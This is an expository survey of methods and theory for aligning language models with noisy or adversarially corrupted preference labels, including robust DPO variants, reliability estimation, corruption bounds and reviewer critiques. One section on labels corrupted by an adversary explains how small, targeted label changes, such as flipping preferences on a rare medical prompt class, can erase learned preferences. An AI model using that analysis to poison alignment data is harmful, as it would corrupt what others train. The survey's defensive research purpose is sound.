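On UltraFeedback, SymPO was 3 points ahead of DPO before the researchers flipped any labels, and its lead grew to about 5 points at ε = 0.4. Over half of the final lead may therefore be unrelated to the added noise. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes SymPO's performance at high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods.

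### When the link between reward and choice is unknown

The link is the function that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the link is the logistic curve. An older model by Louis Thurstone uses the cumulative normal curve, which has a similar shape.

Data can sometimes distinguish two links. If annotators choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the logistic link predicts that they choose A over C 94.1% of the time, and the normal link predicts 95.4%. If the first two probabilities are known exactly, about 3,400 labels comparing A with C are enough to tell, with 95% confidence, which prediction is right.

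This test requires the same link for every pair. If some topics confuse annotators more than others, an 80% share on one pair and a 60% share on another do not show which pair has the larger reward difference. The shares then show only the order of the rewards, provided that annotators choose the better answer in each pair more than half the time.

Charles Manski's 1975 maximum score estimator needs only this condition on the noise. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, it picks the weights that order the most pairs as recorded. Doubling every weight doesn't change how any pair is ordered, so the estimator can recover the direction of the weights but not their size. The pairs must also vary enough that every wrong direction misorders some of them. With n labels, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as many labels instead of four.

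The number of misordered pairs is a symmetric loss, because each pair adds either 0 or 1 to the count and reversing its label swaps the two values. SymPO's sigmoid loss is a smooth version of this count, so it is much easier to minimize.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Developers who want to recover the strength of preferences still have to estimate the noise. RE-PO gives each annotator k a reliability η_k, the probability that a recorded label matches the noise-free preference. For random flips, η_k is one minus that annotator's flip rate. The method uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps.

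In the first step, it computes the probability that each label is correct. If the model currently gives the recorded choice probability p, this is

w = pη/(pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

For an annotator with η = 0.9, a label gets w = 0.9 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and w = 0.32 if the model gives it a probability of 0.05. In the second step, the method trains the policy with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on the opposite label, and sets η_k to the average w of annotator k's labels. The procedure maximizes the exact likelihood of the noisy labels and estimates one flip rate per annotator.

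Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities already equal the clean preference probabilities. It also assumes that these probabilities are not all one half.

This result depends mainly on the model's calibration. In the running example with ε = 0.3, 62% of labels favour A. If the model already gives A its clean probability of 80%, the updates converge to the true reliability of 0.7. If the model has instead fitted the noisy share of 62%, the same updates converge to a reliability of 1, which would mean there is no noise. The theorem gives a way to find the noise once the preferences are known, but the developer is trying to learn those preferences.

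Having several annotators helps only in part, because their labels show who is more reliable but not how reliable each one is. Suppose that, on a certain kind of pair, 74% of one annotator's labels favour A and 62% of another's do. The first figure is 24 points above an even split, twice the second's 12. Let p be the probability that a noise-free label favours A, and let an annotator's reliability be the probability that a label is recorded correctly. The percentages then fit reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 with p = 0.8, but they also fit reliabilities of 1 and 0.75 with p = 0.74.

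In the main experiment, Cao and colleagues trained two language models on comparisons derived from UltraFeedback. These data do not identify annotators, so the method treated all labels as coming from one person. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
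| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The 7-point gain on Mistral required an initial reliability of 0.9. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, less than 3 points above DPO. RE-PO also improved results with three other training losses in most cases, although label smoothing did better on length-adjusted win rate in two of them.

MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people, is a more direct test of the idea. On this dataset, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. In a separate test, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and added known amounts of noise. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones.

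### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Annotators may also make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), which predicts a separate flip probability for each pair from the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their fitted rewards. Training alternates between updating this flip model and updating the policy, using the same likelihood loss as RE-PO but with a flip rate for each pair. A label has no effect on the policy when its predicted flip probability is one half, and pushes the policy toward the answer labelled worse when the probability is higher.

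Two theorems support the method. The first shows that training on the flipped labels gives the same preference model as training on clean ones if the learner knows each pair's flip probability and none equals one half. The second shows that gradient descent quickly finds the flip model if the preference model is already accurate. Its proof also assumes that every clean preference probability is at least a fixed distance from one half, which rules out near-ties. Since each theorem assumes the result that the other is meant to provide, neither covers a learner who starts with no knowledge of the flip probabilities and no accurate preference model.

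To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues generated probabilities from the same kinds of features and reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. They gave FA-DPO only the length features, so that its flip model would not match the true one exactly. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ordered clean test pairs correctly.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% | HH_Golden, no flips | HH_Golden, 40% |
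|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 58.6% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO's performance barely dropped with 40% of labels flipped because the flips affected every label in certain recognizable groups. A flip model that identified those groups could reverse their labels and recover the information. If the 40% had been chosen at random, the flip model would have had no pattern to learn.

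FA-DPO's accuracy also depended on its starting point. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, it reached 97% to 99% when a warm-up phase trained the flip model first, and 77% to 85% without it. This fits the second theorem's requirement for an accurate preference model, since the warm-up uses what the policy has learned before the policy begins to fit the wrong labels.

FA-DPO's features limit which errors it can represent. They stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so the flip model can learn that labels are often wrong when both answers are long, but not that annotators favour the longer answer.

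### Using a few clean labels

Clean labels can separate flips from close calls. In the running example, suppose that 62% of the noisy labels favour A and that 80% do in a smaller clean set. Solving the formula for the observed share gives

ε = (0.80 − 0.62)/(2 × 0.80 − 1) = 0.3.

With 1,000 clean labels and many noisy ones, this estimate of the noise rate is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. If the rate varies across the dataset, estimating it requires more clean labels, because each region needs its own.

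In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method for estimating label-flip rates that vary between answers. The method uses labels for single answers, such as a like or a dislike, and they leave pairs of answers for future work. They note that flip rates for individual answers are generally not identifiable from noisy labels alone.

For each answer, a neural network predicts two rates: μ, the probability that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν, the probability that a bad answer gets a good one. The method converts the recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a corrected label

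(r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

At μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a good label becomes 1.29 and a bad one −0.14. Truly good answers then average 1 over the flips, and truly bad ones average 0. The network adjusts its rates so that the answers with corrected labels resemble the clean set as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the lowest total cost of moving one collection of points onto another. CleanRM then trains the reward model with the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, using the estimated rates for each answer.

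One theorem shows that the corrected loss is unbiased if the rates are correct and sum to less than one for every answer. A second shows that the estimated rates converge to the true rates if the corrected labels converge to the distribution of the clean ones. It also requires clean examples of both good and bad labels near every answer, and the two estimated rates must sum to less than one by a fixed margin, which keeps the denominator away from zero.

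This last premise is strong, because individual corrected labels such as 1.29 and −0.14 cannot have the same distribution as labels of 0 and 1 unless both rates are zero. The proof instead uses the average corrected label for each true label, but the algorithm is not given the true labels of the noisy examples. The theorem therefore does not prove that the algorithm finds the correct rates.

In the experiments, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest at rates that varied between answers. They measured R², the share of variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means the model predicts worse than a constant would.

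| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the strongest rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Varying rates account for most of the improvement over no correction on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and for slightly less than half of it on HelpSteer. Some gain is expected because the simulated rates vary. CleanRM's advantage over TrainRef, which also uses the clean labels, is much smaller. The main comparison does not include a model trained on the clean 5% alone, so it is hard to tell how much the noisy labels contributed. When the researchers used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, the share of safe responses to the adversarial prompts in HarmBench was 66.5% with no correction, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4%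 with CleanRM.

### Errors that annotators share

A different problem arises when most annotators favour the worse answer on a recognizable class of prompts. On medical questions, for example, 70% might choose a confident but wrong answer over a cautious and correct one. Ordinary misjudgment can produce this pattern, as can an adversary.

A learner cannot detect such an error from preference data alone, because the labels would look the same if the confident answers really were better and 70% of annotators recognized this. This is the same reversal between r and −r as before, confined to one class of prompts. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so no comparison links medical answers to answers about cooking, and a learner can reverse the reward on medical prompts without contradicting any label on other prompts.

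In a reward model that shares features across prompts, the medical labels may appear inconsistent with the rest. FA-DPO uses this kind of inconsistency to detect flipped labels. But inconsistency is weak evidence of error, because a good medical answer may need different qualities from a good recipe.

None of the other methods avoids the problem without outside information. Maximum score and symmetric losses follow the majority, so they learn the wrong order for that class. RE-PO can lower its reliability estimates for the people who are right. If the model gives the popular wrong answer a probability of 0.9, a doctor's label for the correct answer gets w = 0.5 even when the doctor's estimated reliability starts at 0.9. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues found that most annotators were reliable but a tail had low estimated reliability. Some annotators in that tail may be careless, and others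 may disagree with the majority.

Outside evidence can settle how much noise there is and what form it takes. A developer can run code, check facts against a reference, ask specialists, or include pairs whose right answer is already known. The CleanRM paper suggests expert audits or repeated annotation as sources of clean labels. Repeated annotation is not a substitute for an expert audit, because it averages out random mistakes but reinforces shared ones. If 11 annotators each independently have a 30% chance of picking the correct medical answer, the majority picks it only about 8% of the time.

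An audit can be small if the auditors know which kind of prompt to check. About 60 expert-checked medical pairs would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the labels favour the worse answer. But if medical prompts make up 2% of the dataset, a random audit would need about 3,000 pairs to include 60 of them. The auditors would also have to examine the medical pairs separately, because if annotators choose correctly 80% of the time elsewhere, the medical errors lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

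## Labels corrupted by an adversary

When most annotators share a misconception about one class of prompts, it can't be detected from the preference data alone. Theorists study a deliberate, worst-case version of this problem, in which a hypothetical adversary sees the data and changes whichever records do the most harm. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also covers careless annotators, software errors and shared misconceptions, as long as they affect no more than the assumed share α of the data.

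### What the adversary may change

Theorems differ in how powerful an adversary they allow. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) lets the adversary inspect all n comparisons and then choose the labels of up to αn of them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) also lets it change the features of the items that annotators compared.

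Weng, He and Zhou (2025) study a weaker adversary in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. They use a model from a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber, in which each label independently has probability α of coming from a bad distribution instead of the clean one. The adversary chooses the bad distribution but not which labels come from it.

In the running example with α = 0.1, the stronger adversary leaves 700 of the 1,000 labels favoring A. The weaker one replaces about 100 random labels with labels favoring B, but about 20 of those already favored B, so about 720 labels favoring A remain. The difference is larger in a dataset with many kinds of prompt, because only the stronger adversary can concentrate its changes on one kind. A model's name doesn't reliably indicate which adversary a theorem assumes. For example, Mandal and colleagues call their model "Huber contamination",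 although their attacker inspects the data first.

### Why more data does not remove the error

Suppose that A wins 58% of a very large number of comparisons and that the adversary can change up to a tenth of the labels (α = 0.1). A's share of the clean labels could be anywhere from 48%, if the adversary changed a tenth of the labels from B to A, to 68%, if it changed a tenth from A to B. The data therefore do not even determine which answer annotators prefer, and more comparisons would only measure the 58% more precisely.

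Random flips at a known rate ε also distort the observed share, but in a known direction, so a learner can correct for them. Knowing α does not allow the same correction, because the adversary chooses the direction.

Even when the labels don't determine which answer is better, the possible loss can be small. With ω = 1, a clean share of 48% means that B is better by 0.08, and a share of 68% means that A is better by 0.75, so a learner who picks A loses at most 0.08. The worst case is an observed share of exactly 50%, where the clean share lies between 40% and 60% and either answer may be better by up to 0.41. By the same argument as for labels that are pure coin flips, every method has an expected loss of at least 0.20 in one of the two extreme cases. For small α this minimum is about 2αω, so no method can guarantee a suboptimality gap that shrinks to zero while α stays fixed.

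### The breaking point is the margin

An adversary can erase a preference by changing a fraction of the labels equal to the margin, |p − 1/2|. In the running example the margin is 0.3, so changing 30% of the labels produces an even split. The threshold of one half for random flips therefore does not carry over, even though an adversary who changes less than half of the labels leaves most of them intact.

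| Clean probability p | Reward difference at ω = 1 | α that erases the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Random flips reduce the margin that an adversary has to overcome. In the running example, flips at ε = 0.3 bring the observed share for A to 62%, a margin of 0.12 over one half. An adversary who then corrupts those labels needs α = 0.12 to erase the margin, instead of 0.3.

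The weaker adversary of the Huber model must corrupt a larger fraction of labels, because some of its replacements match the labels that were already there. It erases the preference when (1 − α)p = 1/2, which gives α = 0.375 for p = 0.8.

A learner who wants to be certain of the direction of the preference can tolerate only half as much corruption. At α = 0.2, the stronger adversary can reduce A's share from 80% to 60%. The majority is still right, but a learner who sees 60% and knows that α is 0.2 must allow for any clean share between 40% and 80%. The learner can be certain of the direction only if the observed majority share exceeds 50% by more than α. If the adversary corrupts as many labels as it can, α must be below 0.15.

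In a dataset with many pairs, α limits the total number of changes. If 2% of comparisons concern medical prompts and p is 0.8 on each of them, changing 0.6% of all labels (0.02 × 0.3) is enough to erase every medical preference. The average loss over all prompts would still be small, because medical prompts are rare. The loss would be much larger if those 2% of comparisons were the only evidence about a kind of answer that the best policy often gives. Coverage conditions limit how often this can happen, and the published bounds depend heavily on them.

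### Bounds under three coverage conditions

Mandal and colleagues gave the first guarantees for learning a policy from corrupted comparisons. They study an agent that takes H steps, and annotators compare complete runs. Both the rewards and the agent's movements between states depend linearly on d known features. The method has three stages:

1. It estimates the reward with a trimmed likelihood, which discards the share α of comparisons that fit worst. The algorithm alternates between fitting the reward and choosing which comparisons to keep.
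2. Where coverage is incomplete, it collects all rewards that fit the data nearly as well as this estimate.
3. It looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of these rewards, using an existing reinforcement-learning method that tolerates corrupted data.

Trimming works best when the corrupted labels contradict the majority. If an adversary with α = 0.1 changes 100 labels from A to B, leaving 700 for A and 300 for B, trimming discards 100 labels for B and fits a share of 78% for A, close to the clean 80%. If the adversary instead changes 100 labels from B to A, trimming discards the 100 remaining labels for B, and the fitted reward difference stays finite only if the size of the reward is limited.

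The bounds assume enough data for corruption to outweigh sampling error. The last two columns show the part that depends on α, with every other factor set to 1.

| Coverage condition | What the data must cover | Growth with α | α = 1% | α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | every feature direction | slightly slower than α | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Generalized coverage ratio | the target policy's average features, with poorly covered directions counting heavily | √α | 0.10 | 0.01 |
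| Relative condition number | the directions that matter to the target policy | α^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The weakest bound scales as α^(1/4), so halving it requires sixteen times less corruption. The fourth root comes from how the algorithm searches for the least favourable reward. The robust reinforcement-learning method returns only the value of a policy, with an error of order √α, and the algorithm estimates slopes from differences between such values, which introduces another square root. The algorithm also needs about d⁵/α³ calls to the method, or 100 billion for d = 10 and α = 0.01, even with H = 1. Under the generalized coverage ratio, a new method returns slopes directly, which avoids the second root and most of the calls. Mandal and colleagues note that neither of these two conditions implies the other.

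Their experiments are preliminary simulations on a large grid, so they provide little evidence about language models. According to Zhou and colleagues, an error in the proof for uniform coverage hid the factor 1/γ, which comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. The July 2026 version does contain a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the runs' feature vectors.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues, in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the analysis to several agents with separate preferences. They measure the distance from a Nash equilibrium, at which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. With uniform coverage, the bound on this distance is again nearly proportional to α. If the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's departures from it, the bound is of order √α. The procedures behind these two bounds are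 computationally impractical, but a faster algorithm achieves a bound of order √α for a less demanding kind of equilibrium.

### Simpler bounds when only the labels change

Zhou and colleagues obtain better bounds by assuming that the adversary can't change the answers' features. They show that RLHF with a linear reward and DPO with log-linear policies both reduce to logistic regression, which estimates weights for predicting yes-or-no labels. A corrupted label can only be A or B, so it shifts the gradient of the loss by a limited amount, and the learner doesn't need trimming or knowledge of α.

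With uniform coverage, the corruption term in the bound for RLHF is

α/(γξ),

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve and ξ measures the variation of the comparisons in their worst-covered direction. With the weaker condition, the term is proportional to √α/γ.

The square root arises because the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few labels, and the proof measures the damage by the root mean square of the changes. If the adversary changes a share α of the labels by 1 and leaves the rest alone, the root mean square is √α. At α = 0.01, the root mean square is 0.1, ten times the average change. Nobody has shown that the square root is necessary. The best known lower bound, which Zhou and colleagues take from reinforcement learning with observed rewards, is proportional to α.

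These bounds become vacuous at low levels of corruption when there are many features. For feature differences of length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then 1/γ is about 5 and no gap can exceed 2. With the 4,096 features in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and constants set to 1, the uniform-coverage bound is vacuous once α is above roughly one label in 10,000. It shows how the error depends on α, but it gives no useful guarantee for a model trained on data with 1% corruption.

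### Corruption before and after privacy noise

Zhou and colleagues also study datasets that contain both privacy noise and corruption. The learner knows the flip rate, ε = 1/(1 + e^λ), which rises as the privacy parameter λ falls. This λ is the budget b from the earlier lower bound.

The learner corrects for the flips as robust DPO does, by dividing by 1 − 2ε. This restores a preference that the flips have shrunk, but it also enlarges any change made to the labels after the flips. In the running example, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the result therefore depends on whether the adversary corrupts the labels before or after the flips.

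| | Corruption first | Flips first |
|---|---|---|
| Clean share for A | 80% | 80% |
| After the first change | 70% | 62% |
| After the second change | 58% | 52% |
| After the learner's correction | 70% | 55% |

If the adversary acts first, the flips shrink its change of 10 points to 4, and the correction restores it to 10. If the adversary acts second, the correction enlarges its change from 10 points to 25. In the theorems, too, corruption after privatization contributes 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much to the error as corruption before it. This factor is 2.2 at λ = 1, 4.1 at λ = 0.5 and 20 at λ = 0.1, so a secure channel between annotator and database matters more when the privacy protection is strong. In both orders, sampling error also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), but more data can reduce it.

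The same algorithm works for both orders without knowing which one applies. For DPO, the algorithm is equivalent to robust DPO. With no adversary, the analysis gives an error of order 1/√n, whereas the earlier proof had a term of order n^(−1/4).

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the order matters outside the linear setting by training GPT-2 Large with robust DPO on synthetic financial advice. The full dataset had 1,697 comparisons, with the low-risk answer counted as correct. Another language model judged the trained model's answers against the starting model's, with five runs per setting.

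| Privacy parameter λ | Win rate, corruption first | Win rate, flips first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The differences go in the predicted direction, although the standard deviations are between 2.6 and 5.1 points. The "adversary" in this test set a random 10% of labels to the wrong answer rather than choosing which labels to corrupt. It also produced more wrong labels when it acted second (about 44% of the final labels at λ = 0.5, compared with 40% when it acted first). This difference may explain the result without a worst-case argument.

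### When the adversary cannot choose its targets

Weng and colleagues show that the square root disappears in the Huber model. Each label then has the same probability α of being bad, so the expected label on any comparison moves by an amount of order α, and the root mean square is also of order α. With corruption first, their bound for the gap is a coverage factor times

√(log N/n)/(1 − 2ε) + α,

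where N is the number of candidate policies. With flips first, α becomes α/(1 − 2ε).

The algorithm comes from *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference and the corrected label. The squared loss is bounded, so a single corrupted label cannot add an arbitrarily large penalty. Its corruption terms were √α and √(α/(1 − 2ε)), and Weng and colleagues improve both with a sharper analysis. At α = 0.01 without privacy noise, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

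These results also cover nonlinear rewards, and the same paper gives the first such bounds for online training. For rewards between 0 and R, the coverage factor still contains e^(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5. Even with every other factor set to 1, the bound is then vacuous when α exceeds about 0.02%. Weng and colleagues leave open whether similar bounds hold for general policy classes against an adversary who sees the data first.

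For privacy noise alone, *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* proves that a loss based on the exact likelihood of the noisy labels achieves a rate with the best possible dependence on 1 − 2ε. Earlier analysis had found only a suboptimal rate for this loss, which was one reason for designing corrected losses such as robust DPO's. The paper's 2026 conference version supports the analysis with experiments on safety preference data.

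### Corrupted labels that become rare

It is possible to prove that the error vanishes if the corrupted share of labels is assumed to vanish too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption for a method called R³M. Each comparison i has its own offset δ_i, which is added to the reward difference inside the logistic function. The offset is zero for a clean label, and a large negative offset makes the wrong choice likely. The method estimates the reward and the offsets together, with a penalty proportional to the total size of the offsets, so that most of them stay at zero.

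In practice, this caps each label's influence on the reward model. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of offset, every label to which the model gives a probability below 90% has the same influence, 0.1. Under the ordinary loss, a label with a probability of 5% would have an influence of 0.95.

The theorem covers a finite number of prompts and answers. If s labels have non-zero offsets, the squared error of the reward is at most of order

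(s + number of prompt–answer combinations)/n.

The error tends to zero only if the number of corrupted labels, s, grows more slowly than the total number of labels, n. An example is s rising from 100 to 1,000 as n rises from 10,000 to a million. If 10% of labels are corrupted at every dataset size, s/n stays at 0.1 and the bound stops improving. The offsets must also stay below a fixed limit. This adversary sets them before the labels are drawn, so it cannot react to the annotators' choices.

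The theorem covers R³M only at a setting where it reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. It sets the penalty coefficient to 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over n labels. An offset of size δ then adds δ/n to the penalty term and lowers the average loss by less than δ/n, so the best value of every offset is zero. The bound therefore describes what ordinary training achieves when outliers are rare. It agrees with the √α bound of Zhou and colleagues, since s/n corresponds to α and the theorem bounds the square of the error.

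Bukharin and colleagues found that R³M with larger penalties outperformed standard RLHF on all three simulated robots they tested. They introduced noise either by raising the noise scale ω or by simulating annotators who gave too much weight to the end of each run. These tests are useful, but neither kind of noise is confined to a few outliers. The DPO version of R³M also outperformed ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarization with Llama-2-7B, with and without added random label flips.

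### Losses that ignore extreme outliers

R³M limits the influence of a suspicious label. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) propose Hölder-DPO, a loss under which that influence falls to zero. They describe it as the first alignment loss with a provable "redescending" property.

The definition uses the influence function, which is the derivative of the learned parameters with respect to the share of flipped labels in the data, taken where that share is zero. A loss is redescending if the influence of a flipped label tends to zero as the reward of the wrongly rejected answer tends to infinity. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and two other variants lack this property.

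If the policy gives the recorded choice probability u, Hölder-DPO with its default setting minimizes the average of

−3u² + 2u³.

Differentiating with respect to the fitted reward difference gives a pull of 6u²(1 − u)², compared with 1 − u for DPO. The learning rate can rescale each column, so only the relative values within a column matter.

| Probability u of the recorded choice | Pull in DPO | Pull in Hölder-DPO |
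|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.154 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0006 |

DPO gives the most gradient weight to the labels that the policy contradicts most, while Hölder-DPO gives them almost none. This property is less unusual than the comparison with DPO variants suggests, because the weight under SymPO's sigmoid loss, u(1 − u), also vanishes for these labels. The default Hölder-DPO loss is also symmetric, since its values at u and 1 − u always sum to −1. Like SymPO's loss, it therefore keeps the same minimum under uniform random flips but does not recover the size of a preference.

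Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate the share of flipped labels and to find them. This requires the true preference model to give flipped labels almost no probability, an assumption they call tail contamination. More precisely, the average of u² over flipped labels must be close to zero. In the running example, this average is 0.16 for flipped labels and 0.52 for clean ones, because one clean label in five already favours B. The assumption suits pairs with an obvious right answer, but on close pairs a clean minority label looks the same as a flipped one.

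The experiments flipped up to 40% of labels at random. On IMDb reviews, Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than the competing methods at every flip rate. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% with the default exponent of 2, 41% with an exponent of 6 and 44% with 8, so a developer would need to know the true rate to choose the right exponent. On a cleaned version of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, Hölder-DPO detected flipped labels nearly perfectly. On multilingual dialogue with 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model won 63.1% of comparisons after training with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with the best competing method and 58.0% with DPO.

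The method estimated that about 25% of the labels in the original helpful-harmless data were contaminated, even with no added flips. Removing the suspicious labels improved the results of every method tested. But in many of the removed pairs, both answers supplied information that a model should refuse to give. Annotators may have found such pairs hard to rank, in which case the 25% includes close calls as well as mistakes.

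None of these experiments involved an adversary, and the redescending property does not imply that a method tolerates any corruption fraction. The property concerns labels that strongly contradict the policy, but an adversary can change labels on pairs where u is near one half and the pull is large. It also describes only the effect of the first few corrupted labels. In the running example, suppose the adversary changes a share α of the labels from A to B and the learner minimizes the Hölder-DPO loss exactly. The fitted preference for A is then 100% for every α below 0.3 and zero for every α above 0.3. The derivative at α = 0 is therefore zero, which suggests that corruption has no influence, despite the drop at 0.3.

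## How reviewers test a noise guarantee

Hölder-DPO has a correctly proved robustness property, but in the running example it learns the wrong preference once an adversary changes slightly more than 30% of the labels. Peer reviewers are often the first outsiders to look for such gaps between what a theorem proves and the protection it seems to offer. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has published reviews of several papers on label noise and the authors' replies.

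The conference also asks authors to look for these gaps themselves. In its submission checklist, NeurIPS (2022) told them to point out strong assumptions, with "noiseless settings" as one example, and to consider how robust their results are when those assumptions fail and how that might happen in practice. The wording current in April 2026, in the *paper information checklist*, is almost the same. In the 2022 checklist, NeurIPS also promised to instruct reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, and NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of evaluation and dataset papers that authors should generally be rewarded for it.

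### What reviewers asked and authors answered

In 2013, a reviewer caught a mistake in the noise level reported by Natarajan and colleagues. They had claimed 88% accuracy with 80% of the labels flipped, but they had reached 80% by adding the flip rates of the two classes. The share of flipped labels is a weighted average of the two rates, in this case 40%. They agreed. The reviewer added that learning is hardest when the flip rate approaches one half, because a dataset with every label flipped is trivially easy to learn from.

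Another reviewer of the same paper asked whether a constant flip rate for each class is realistic. The authors replied that they did not claim it was, but that nobody had proved a guarantee for the losses they studied even under this simple model, almost two decades after the first work on classification with random noise. A third reviewer asked about noise that varies between examples. The authors agreed that a model in which errors become rarer further from the boundary between the classes would be more realistic. Bradley–Terry labels behave this way.

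A reviewer of *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, a 2015 NeurIPS paper, raised the same question about realism. The paper studies uniform label flips and a loss equal to one minus the score for the recorded label, which is symmetric in the sense used for SymPO. The reviewer found it odd to flip labels uniformly and asked what the results meant for finite samples. The authors defended uniform flips as a reasonable first approximation to error-prone human annotators, and as a case to understand before turning to errors that depend on difficulty. They also noted that the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in their bounds appears in known lower bounds, which means that it comes from the data and a better proof could not remove it. The reviewer supported the paper but still thought uniform flips "too harsh a noise model".

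In 2020, reviewers of a paper by Xu and colleagues focused on its assumption that a random run of the better policy wins with probability at least one half plus C₀ times the difference in expected reward. One reviewer called this assumption "very strong" and wrote that decades of behavioural economics show that real people will not satisfy it. This reviewer asked for a wider family of choice models and an analysis of how violating the assumption would affect the bounds. Two others also worried that the paper's assumptions were too strong.

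The authors replied that the proof also works for other functions of the difference in expected reward, including the logistic one, as long as the slope stays above a positive minimum. They left the effect of violating the assumption to future work. They also gave an example where choices between single runs follow the Bradley–Terry model but the assumption fails. One policy always earns 0.501. The other earns 0.75 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.5. With ω = 1, the worse policy wins 50.04% of comparisons.

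The example also allows a small version of the analysis the reviewer wanted. Suppose the first policy earns a different fixed amount. When annotators are noisy (ω = 1), it loses the majority only if its advantage in expected reward is below about 0.003, so the violation is minor and a learner who follows the majority gives up very little. When annotators are nearly noiseless (ω = 0.1), it loses the majority whenever its advantage is below about 0.14, which makes the violation serious.

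The meta-reviewer of Xu and colleagues' paper, the senior reviewer in charge of the decision, raised a more basic objection. People compare runs to reveal the reward function, the meta-reviewer argued, and there is no good reason to count their choices as votes for the policies that produced the runs. The example supports this. If ω is known, Bradley–Terry labels on single runs identify the differences between rewards of 0, 0.501 and 0.75, and a learner who fits those differences and then averages over the runs picks the right policy. Xu and colleagues had called their assumptions necessary for recovering the best policy, but that holds only for learners who count votes. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance and left it to the scientific community to judge the assumptions.

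Reviewers can also misread an assumption. One asked Xu and colleagues to let the inequality hold only with some probability. They answered that the inequality is already about a probability, taken over random runs and random choices, so a good policy may lose many individual comparisons.

### Setting the flip rate to one half and above

The quickest check on a published bound is to set ε to 1/2. The labels then carry no information, so a correct bound cannot guarantee more than a learner could achieve by ignoring them. The robust DPO bound passes because it contains 1/(1 − 2ε), which becomes infinite. Im and Li's theorem also passes, because its condition on ε excludes 1/2 for any finite number of labels.

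A small gap at ε = 1/2 can be correct. If β = 10 in the running example and the starting model gives A and B equally often, the optimal penalized policy gives A only 53.5% of the time. A learner who ignores the labels and keeps the starting model falls short by 0.05, because the penalty leaves little to learn.

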